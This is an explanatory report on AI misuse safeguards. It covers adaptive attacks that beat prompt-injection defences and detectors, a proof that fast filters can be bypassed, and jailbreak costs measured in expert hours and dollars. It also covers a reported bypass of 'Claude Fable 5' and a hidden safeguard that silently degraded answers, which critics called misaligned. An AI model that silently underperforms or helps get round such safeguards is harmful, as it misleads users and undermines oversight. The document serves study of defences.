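| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known injections | 96% |
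| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for all three |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disturbs a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a hidden dummy request | 76% or 95%, depending on the attacker's knowledge |

Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign on the same benchmark where its developers had reported 2%. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks.

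These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues kept to each one's original test procedure where they could. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence would break, not how long it would last. In the detector tests, the search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service doesn't have to reveal. The human participants had less information and still succeeded in every case. On a subset that both attacked, the people collectively broke everything and the program broke 69%.

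Tests of MELON come closest to directly measuring how much secrecy helps. MELON detects prompt injections by running the model a second time with a dummy request that the attacker is not supposed to know. A search with no knowledge of the defence beat it by chance 76% of the time, while a search with full knowledge of the paper and the code beat it 95% of the time. Secrecy would thus have stopped about one in five of the attacks that an informed attacker could carry out. That is a real benefit, but about three in four attempts would still have succeeded. The figures come from a single defence on a single model, and the uninformed attacker could still try repeatedly and learn from the results.

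Model Armor is a proprietary Google product, while the other three detectors are published models. Its result was in the same range as two of theirs, which gives no sign that a closed design helped once the attacker could see the scores. This is weaker evidence, because the products differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. Hiding a design could be justified for the same reasons. For testing, however, they recommend that companies give human attackers the details of every defence in the system.

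### Newer tests, and defences outside the model

Some researchers now treat testing against an attacker who knows the defence as the minimum standard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only for such attackers, and flags the one defence for which this test would have taken too many resources. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) shows why this standard matters. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier whose weights Meta has published, recognised all 50 harmful prompts under a generic attack, but only one under an attack adapted to the classifier with the same budget.

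The same paper proposes a detector called LADE. The researchers retrained LADE on examples that had evaded it, then let the attacker start again. The retrained version caught 48% of the harmful prompts, compared with 24% for the original, so about half of the attacks still worked.

Defences work better when they do not rely on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's prompt and learned from each failure over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that depended on the model eventually broke. The only defence that held was a check in the surrounding software, which inspected each reply before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

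*AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that tries to establish what caused an AI agent to take each action. Its designers tested it with a version of Nasr and colleagues' attack method and reported that the attack succeeded 6.56% of the time on one model and 9.84% on another. Allowing 500 queries per case instead of 200 did not raise the rate on the one model where they tried it. These rates represent only four and six successes in 61 cases, and the designers were testing their own work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that attacks on a defence outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time before adaptation and 2.6% after. It describes these results, which come from three runs, as preliminary.

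An external check has an advantage when the rule is precise. Software can compare a reply with a known password, or block payments to accounts that are not on a list, and its designer can publish the rule. Nobody has such an exact rule for whether a chemistry answer would help a poisoner, so developers use classifiers, which have the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues exploited.

### A theoretical limit on filters

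A mathematical result suggests that some harmful prompts could pass a filter even if its design never leaked. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that decides which prompts may reach a powerful model that its operator does not trust. The paper assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot use the model's weights or internal workings, though the filter's builders may query the model while training the filter. Innocent users can write a great many different prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.

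The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that the sender can prepare quickly but that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computation. Cryptographers have proposed a way to build one, and its security depends on a calculation that they believe nobody can speed up.

Let G be a source of innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues show that there is a model M′ and a source of harmful prompts G′ such that, for every filter F that is significantly faster than M′,

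Pr[F accepts a prompt from G] ≈ Pr[F accepts a prompt from G′].

If the filter accepts 99% of innocent prompts, it must also accept about 99% of the harmful ones. Roughly speaking, the harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The same G′ works against every sufficiently fast filter, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the developer chose, and hiding the filter's design adds no protection in this setting.

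In another version of the theorem, the model and the malicious user share a secret key, and then even much slower filters fail. Ball and colleagues also prove that output filters can fail, because a model's harmful outputs may be indistinguishable from safe ones even to a filter with more computing time than the model. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. This second result matters for harder cases, such as a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

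The result rules out a general method for making any model safe with a fast filter that has no access to the model's internals. It does not show that filters fail on the models companies sell today. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it has to solve the puzzle and then act on what it finds. They argue that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked equally artificial, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

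A developer can still train the model itself to judge requests, build a filter that reads the model's internal state, or use a filter as capable as the model, although someone must then make sure that the filter is trustworthy. An ordinary filter that uses little compute can also stop the many people who have no puzzle to send. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety. This is true if safety means a guarantee for every possible model, but their theorem does not measure how much a filter reduces misuse of a particular one.

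### The safeguard that users could not see

In June 2026 Anthropic tried a form of secrecy meant to hinder probing. It disclosed that a safeguard existed but planned to hide when it was active. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, was to give weaker help with requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as designing the infrastructure for training very large models, without telling the user. On other restricted subjects, including biology and cybersecurity, the user would see a notice that an older model was answering.

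Anthropic's original system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, listed altered prompts and adjustments to the model's internal workings among the methods. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's launch announcement omitted this category.

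Anthropic had separate reasons for the restriction and for concealing it. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical barrier would also restrict people who ignored the terms. Willison quotes the company's explanation for the concealment, which was that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. Hidden safeguards could have a narrower target, so Anthropic could ship sooner with very few false positives.

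Much of the criticism concerned the concealment. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. It also reports researcher Nathan Lambert's objection that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that users also worried that they had paid for work the model had not done as they expected.

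Other critics rejected the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to limit this use but calls hiding the limit a serious mistake.

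Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now go visibly to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and developers who use the API are told why a request was refused. Engadget stresses that the restriction itself remains.

The hidden version did withhold the verdict on each request, which the visible version reveals. The search program that beat the detectors in the 2025 study relied on such feedback. A competitor who sees the notice knows that a request has failed and can try another. Without the notice, the competitor must judge from the quality of the answer. But a company that builds training systems can run the code it receives and compare it with the work of other models, and the system card had given it reason to be suspicious. The well-funded rivals that worried Anthropic could therefore detect the degradation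 more easily than a student or a small laboratory could.

Anthropic's statement credited the hidden version with speed and precision but did not claim that it gave stronger protection. The gain in precision was probably real, since a spokesperson told Goldman after the reversal that users might see more false positives, and the revised system card puts robustness and coverage ahead of precision for now. But outsiders could not have checked the hidden version's precision. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that complaints expose wrongful refusals, but users affected by hidden degradation do not know they have anything to complain about. If the safeguard needed more work before users could see it operating, the first version relied on secrecy by Anthropic's own account.

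### Secrets worth keeping, and for how long

Some secrets are worth keeping. Estimates of how long they last can only be rough, because they are inferred from how each secret leaks rather than measured.

Held-out test questions are valuable because, as Nasr and colleagues observe, defences that only report near-zero attack rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. An evaluator that runs the questions on its own machines could keep them secret for years. Testing a hosted model, however, means sending the questions to the developer's servers. A cautious evaluator would treat them as exposed after one use, and even one that trusts the developer should replace some of them for each new model. Adaptive testing depends less on keeping questions secret, because the attackers design their attacks after the developer has finished the defence.

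A detection threshold probably stays secret for much less time. Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin" around what its cyber classifiers are meant to block, a band of mostly harmless requests that are also blocked so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It publishes detailed lists of what falls into each category, so honest users know what to expect without knowing the exact boundary. Someone who can send many requests and see which are blocked might map the boundary around one subject within days. Secrecy is useful if the operator limits requests and moves the threshold from time to time.

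Coordinated disclosure keeps the details of an attack secret only until the developer has a repair. For a particular jailbreak, that may take days or weeks, unless someone else discovers it first. If the attack exploits a weakness that nobody knows how to remove, there is no set date for ending the secrecy, and the developer is relying on obscurity again. This reliance can affect a risk rating, as in Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. One of the four scores it adds up, discoverability, is zero when a trusted person keeps the technique confidential and highest when the technique is public. A leak can therefore raise the rating even though the model has not changed. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the final level when no repair is likely soon.

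System prompts, at the other extreme, are hard to keep secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* placed secrets in the prompts of three commercial models with their default safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all of the secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them, because it sees no cybersecurity risk in disclosing them. Other companies that build products on these models sometimes write their own system prompts, and a company that puts a password in one should expect it to leak quickly. The password is safer in the company's ordinary software, where the model never reads it.

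## How much the strongest misuse safeguards withstand

If a company cannot count on its system prompts or detection thresholds staying secret for long, most of its protection has to come from making attacks difficult even for someone who already knows roughly how the safeguards work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The practical question is how much effort a working jailbreak takes. Testing laboratories rate safes in the same way, by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools.

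Researchers have measured how many hours of expert work and how many dollars in queries it takes to break these safeguards. Neither figure means much unless we also know what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that only produces what a search engine would have found does little harm, however cheap it is, but somebody planning to sabotage a power grid may find an expensive one well worth the money.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

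Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly.

Anthropic uses the rules to generate very large numbers of artificial training examples. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers then alter these examples to produce more, and add large pools of harmless requests and answers to reduce false alarms. They train two classifiers on this data. The output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, and stops many of the known universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer most harmful requests in a whole domain.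 The input classifier can catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

When a new threat appears, the company can add a rule, generate examples of the threat and retrain the classifier. The rules can be replaced like a cryptographic key, although an outsider could guess most of them. Most of the protection should also remain if the rules are published, because knowing that a classifier blocks questions about nerve agents does not tell anyone how to get one past it.

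Anthropic reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% against a model with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But the 4.4% rate is per attempt, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, the attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 16 attempts. The true number is probably higher, because real attempts resemble one another and tend to fail together, and monitoring staff may close the account first.

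Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, because an attacker can reuse the same one for each new question. Participants in its bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the first system. In later tests, Anthropic found two broad kinds of attack that the system handled badly, partly because it judged requests and answers separately.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor, which uses an "exchange" classifier to judge each answer together with the request behind it. In human testing, this classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing, Anthropic first screens exchanges with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes as it works. These numbers can indicate harmful content before the model has written an answer. Only exchanges that the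 probe flags go on to the more demanding second stage. Perez and Sharma report that the complete system needs a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needed by itself.

| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% (about 1 in 260) | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| Result against attackers | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
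| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in the bounty programme | None in over 1,700 hours |

All these figures come from Anthropic's own tests. The two results against attackers use different measures, so comparing them does not show how many times stronger the successor is. The testers averaged nearly two attempts a minute. Many attempts were presumably automated or small variations on earlier ones, so the hours spent are a better measure of the effort required than the number of attempts.

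Perez and Sharma also counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew answers to all eight test questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that drew fewer answers would not have counted, although a poisoner may need only one.

Attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Some of the attacks that first-generation safeguards were vulnerable to cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%. Other attacks lowered the score less, and Anthropic expects attackers to look for methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

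### The arithmetic of layers

Developers rarely rely on a single classifier, and the usual argument for using several layers is that their miss rates multiply. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

Even a small overlap spoils the multiplication. Suppose that 1% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three layers, and that the layers' other misses are independent. Each layer still misses 10% overall, which means about 9.1% of the remaining attacks, and the proportion that gets through is

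0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107,

or about 1.1%. That is more than ten times the figure for independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness. An adaptive attacker does worse damage, because someone who discovers the shared weakness can stop using any other attack.

The multiplication also assumes that each layer can block an attack by itself. That isn't true when a probe decides what a second classifier checks, because the classifier never receives the attacks that the probe misses. If each missed 10% independently, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of attacks would get through, compared with 10% for either one alone.

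In this arrangement, an exchange is refused only if both stages flag it, so their false alarm rates multiply. If, hypothetically, a probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of those, only 0.05% of harmless exchanges are refused. The developer can therefore set the probe to flag generously, so that it misses very little, without annoying many users. Anthropic's second stage combines the probe's evidence with an external classifier. In its tests, each caught things the other missed, as layers should if they are to fail independently.

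Researchers have defeated layered systems. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The price in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its staff need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the institute's first public analysis of tests that began in November 2023. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within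 six months.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject. Davies reports five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The model's general capability matters much less, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains in resistance to investment in engineering, which seems to have mostly improved protection against biological misuse.

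The institute's testers still broke every system they tried. At an assumed $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $700, which would not stop a criminal group that could find a willing expert. The work also has to be done only once, because the finder can give a universal jailbreak to others. The time needed to find a jailbreak therefore protects a model only from people who must find one themselves. Protection from everyone else depends on the finder keeping the jailbreak secret until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

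### The price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has estimated how much money it takes to get past models' safeguards. In July 2026 it sent several hundred thousand prompts to the flagship models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) draws on 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

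The researchers tried the attacks on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they worked in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, and finally on at least three quarters of all 72 to count as a universal jailbreak. This bar is lower than Perez and Sharma's eight out of eight, so with the same set of attacks, a result of zero universal jailbreaks is harder for a developer to get on FAR.AI's test.

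| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

The researchers used automated graders to classify attacks as successes or failures. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the graders counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. The counts of successful attacks on Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

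The $58 is an average over every jailbreak found, each of which needed to be universal in only one domain. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding a first jailbreak in a chosen domain, allowing for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. They estimate that this would cost an attacker between $102 (chemistry) and $206 (cyber) for Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

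Neither range includes biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to claim that an attack costing $58 worked in every domain. Experts built ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous Grok model and none for Grok 4.5, though Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other four domains. This fits the institute's finding that developers have done most of their work on biology.

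The $14,200 figure measures how long FAR.AI searched, not what a jailbreak of Fable 5 costs, which is why Grok 4.5 gets the same figure in biology. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, statisticians can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would succeed. Timm and colleagues convert that limit into money using the price of each attempt and the number of attempts needed to test each attack. If FAR.AI tried another 1,000 attacks and they all failed, the figure would roughly double, although the models would be no stronger.

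FAR.AI acknowledges that its dollar figures assume an attacker who has its software, so they are better for ranking models than as absolute prices. It also acknowledges that the graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have helped anyone. Jailbroken models gave worse answers in Anthropic's GPQA tests, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

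The largest omission is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because running them for every request and model would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, stresses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test. Nasr and colleagues' results give good reason to believe him, since adaptive attacks broke defences that had stopped nearly every fixed one. The test did show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist known techniques in new combinations, and a model that fails even this test has weak safeguards.

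Newer figures come from Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models privately for AI laboratories and in December launched a public tracker at its own expense. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, mentions the tracker's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but gives no numbers for it. For prompt injection, a different risk, it reports how often attackers compromised a model within 15 attacks, from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A success rate with a stated number of attempts comes closer to measuring the effort an attack takes than a success rate alone.

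### The Fable 5 bypass

The US government cut off access to Fable 5 because someone had found a way past its safeguards, and only a month later FAR.AI failed to find one.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, with the hidden restriction on AI development that it abandoned a day later. It gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials on Thursday night about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night and the next morning.

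On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

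Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique it described. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

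A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. On this reading, the safeguard failed because someone got answers to requests that Anthropic had built classifiers to block.

Anthropic judged that the researchers had only reached the safety margin of mostly harmless requests. It found that three less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask.

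Both readings can be true, because a safeguard can fail to stop what it was meant to stop without the attacker gaining anything. The comparison with other models is good evidence that this attacker gained little. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, but anyone with access to the same models and Amazon's report could repeat it. The comparison does not show whether a similar method would have worked on more dangerous requests, which is presumably what officials wanted to know on the Friday afternoon. Anthropic says that government testers later examined both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

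The 99% figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic had already studied. It is evidence that Anthropic can repair a reported jailbreak within three weeks. FAR.AI's test in mid-July, after the repair, is better evidence of how Fable 5 would fare against the next technique.

A wide safety margin also means that the classifiers block more harmless requests, and anyone who gets one of these answered with a jailbreak can report it as a failure. Fable 5 had the widest margin Anthropic had ever used, so minor bypasses were almost certain to turn up. Outsiders could tell these from serious ones only if they knew where the margin ended, and Anthropic did not publish its detailed lists of blocked uses until after the model returned.

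### Rating a jailbreak

The companies and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Alongside the lists, Anthropic published a draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five bands, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's scores on the four axes in the table determine its band.

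| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond the tools already available |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less skill and effort |
| Discoverability | An attacker can get hold of the technique more easily |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Assessors may raise the final level but not lower it.

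Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have given an attacker a great deal, if no other tool could find it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour from the same model rates CJS-0. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the report's technique would also score at or near zero for capability gain.

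The baseline for this axis includes other companies' models, so when one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models rate as less serious, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. This fairly describes what a single jailbreak adds, but if each company rates its own jailbreaks this way, a task that several poorly guarded models can perform may rate CJS-0 at all of them, however dangerous it is.

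A technique scores zero on the discoverability axis if it takes months of specialist work to find, but also if a reporter merely keeps it confidential. Some credit for secrecy is reasonable, because a developer has more time to repair a technique that only one trustworthy researcher knows. But unlike the need for months of work, which is an obstacle for every attacker, a reporter's silence does not stop someone else from finding the same technique.

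By FAR.AI's figures, a random search on Grok 4.5 can find a universal jailbreak for about $58. Suppose a researcher finds one this way and tells only the developer. The draft gives a discoverability score of zero to a jailbreak reported confidentially, but it gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. Both rules fit this jailbreak, so an assessor would have to choose between them. A developer that rates its own jailbreaks could also lower the score by persuading the finder to stay silent, without fixing anything.

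It would be clearer to score only how much effort an outsider would need to find the technique again, and to record separately who already knows it. Leaks would then change the record of who knows, which determines how quickly the developer must act. The score would change only if somebody found an easier way to search.

A newer proposal partly does this. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a draft framework for use across companies by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has four similar axes, each scored from zero to three, and gives capability gain the most weight. The ease-of-discovery score is zero when an attacker would need to spend heavily on computing, or would need privileged access or special infrastructure, and three when anyone can look the technique up. As Tom's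 Hardware describes it, the zero depends on what an attacker would need to find the technique, not on anyone's promise to keep it secret. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the first version before then.

### Paying people to report

A developer can rate and fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers across the industry still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

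A bounty makes reporting more attractive, which should draw in some of the good hackers who, in Park and Park's model, stay away from closed systems. It also helps show how much effort a jailbreak takes. If a company offers a large reward and many skilled people try for it without success, finding a jailbreak probably takes more effort than the reward is worth to them. An unclaimed reward is much weaker evidence if few people knew about it, or if the rules excluded methods a real attacker would use.

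A developer offering a bounty cannot outbid every criminal buyer. If a model can be broken for $58, a modest bounty would bring in hundreds of reports, many of them variations on the same few weaknesses, and the developer would do better to look for those weaknesses itself.

### What a sophisticated attacker can afford

Eric Rescorla, the security engineer who wrote *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, thinks developers cannot practically prevent sophisticated misuse. Most of the price data support him for such attackers. Government testers broke every system they tried, and the longest time Davies mentions is less than a working day. An intelligence service could easily afford $14,200, and it would use the adaptive methods that FAR.AI left out.

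The best evidence that safeguards can withstand more comes from Anthropic's own testing. Testers spent 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which comes to $170,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, many times the amount FAR.AI could confirm. But Anthropic chose the testers and the strict definition of success, and the UK institute announced its automated technique the following month. A state could also afford far more than 1,700 hours.

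Safeguards that can be broken are still useful, because the longer a jailbreak takes to find, the more skilled an attacker has to be. When an expert could find a universal jailbreak in ten minutes, a persistent amateur might have found one too. That is much less likely when it takes an expert seven hours, and a lone attacker who cannot find an expert or buy a finished jailbreak may have to give up. Most people who want to misuse a model are presumably closer to that lone attacker in skill and resources than to an intelligence service, though nobody has counted them.

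The larger problem for developers is that attackers can choose among models. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses to help with a chemical weapon can try Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for chemistry costs about $102. Fable 5's safeguards then matter only if Grok 4.5 isn't good enough for the task. In biology, all four models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so none of them is an obviously cheaper alternative.

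## Restricting who may use a model

Skilled attackers can get past most classifiers if they try for long enough, so developers of the most dangerous models have begun to limit who may use those models. Under restricted access, a developer offers a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to people and organisations it has approved. The developer can publish its approval rules without weakening them much, because the protection comes from accounts and credentials that it can cancel. But it has to trust everybody who holds those credentials.

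### What each kind of check verifies

Most programmes combine several of the methods in this table.

| Method | What the developer verifies | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation list | The organisation is real and has work the model would help with | Which employees and contractors use the model, and for what |
| Identity check | The applicant has a genuine ID or a registered business | What the applicant intends, and who uses the account later |
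| Tiered permissions | The applicant's job calls for the abilities in that tier | Whether the owner of each target has agreed to the test |
| Staged release | How the model behaves with a small group of users | How later users will behave |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who want OpenAI's less restricted cyber models must show government ID and go through "know-your-customer" screening, as they would at a bank. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, so a stolen password is not enough. These checks make a person easier to ban or prosecute, but they cannot show what that person plans to do.

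Litan, an analyst quoted in IT Brew (2025), said that OpenAI's ID check at the time verified organisations but not their individual users. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its cyber programme, OpenAI says it does not expect the extra questions to prevent all misuse. It relies on them together with its other safeguards.

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four increasingly large versions between February and November and looking for misuse between releases. It published the largest after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller ones.

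### From Glasswing to verification tiers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which initially gave access to Claude Mythos Preview by invitation to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

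In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each had to meet security requirements first, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week later, members could upgrade to Mythos 5, until the export-control order suspended access. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and it offers the newest version to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

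On 6 October Anthropic moved from a list of chosen partners to a programme that anyone on a paid plan can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and Glasswing's members move into the highest.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
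| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic checks some of the requirements itself. It prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as a testing firm's entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. It works with the US government to review every application for the top tier. Its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the settings meet the tier's rules. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

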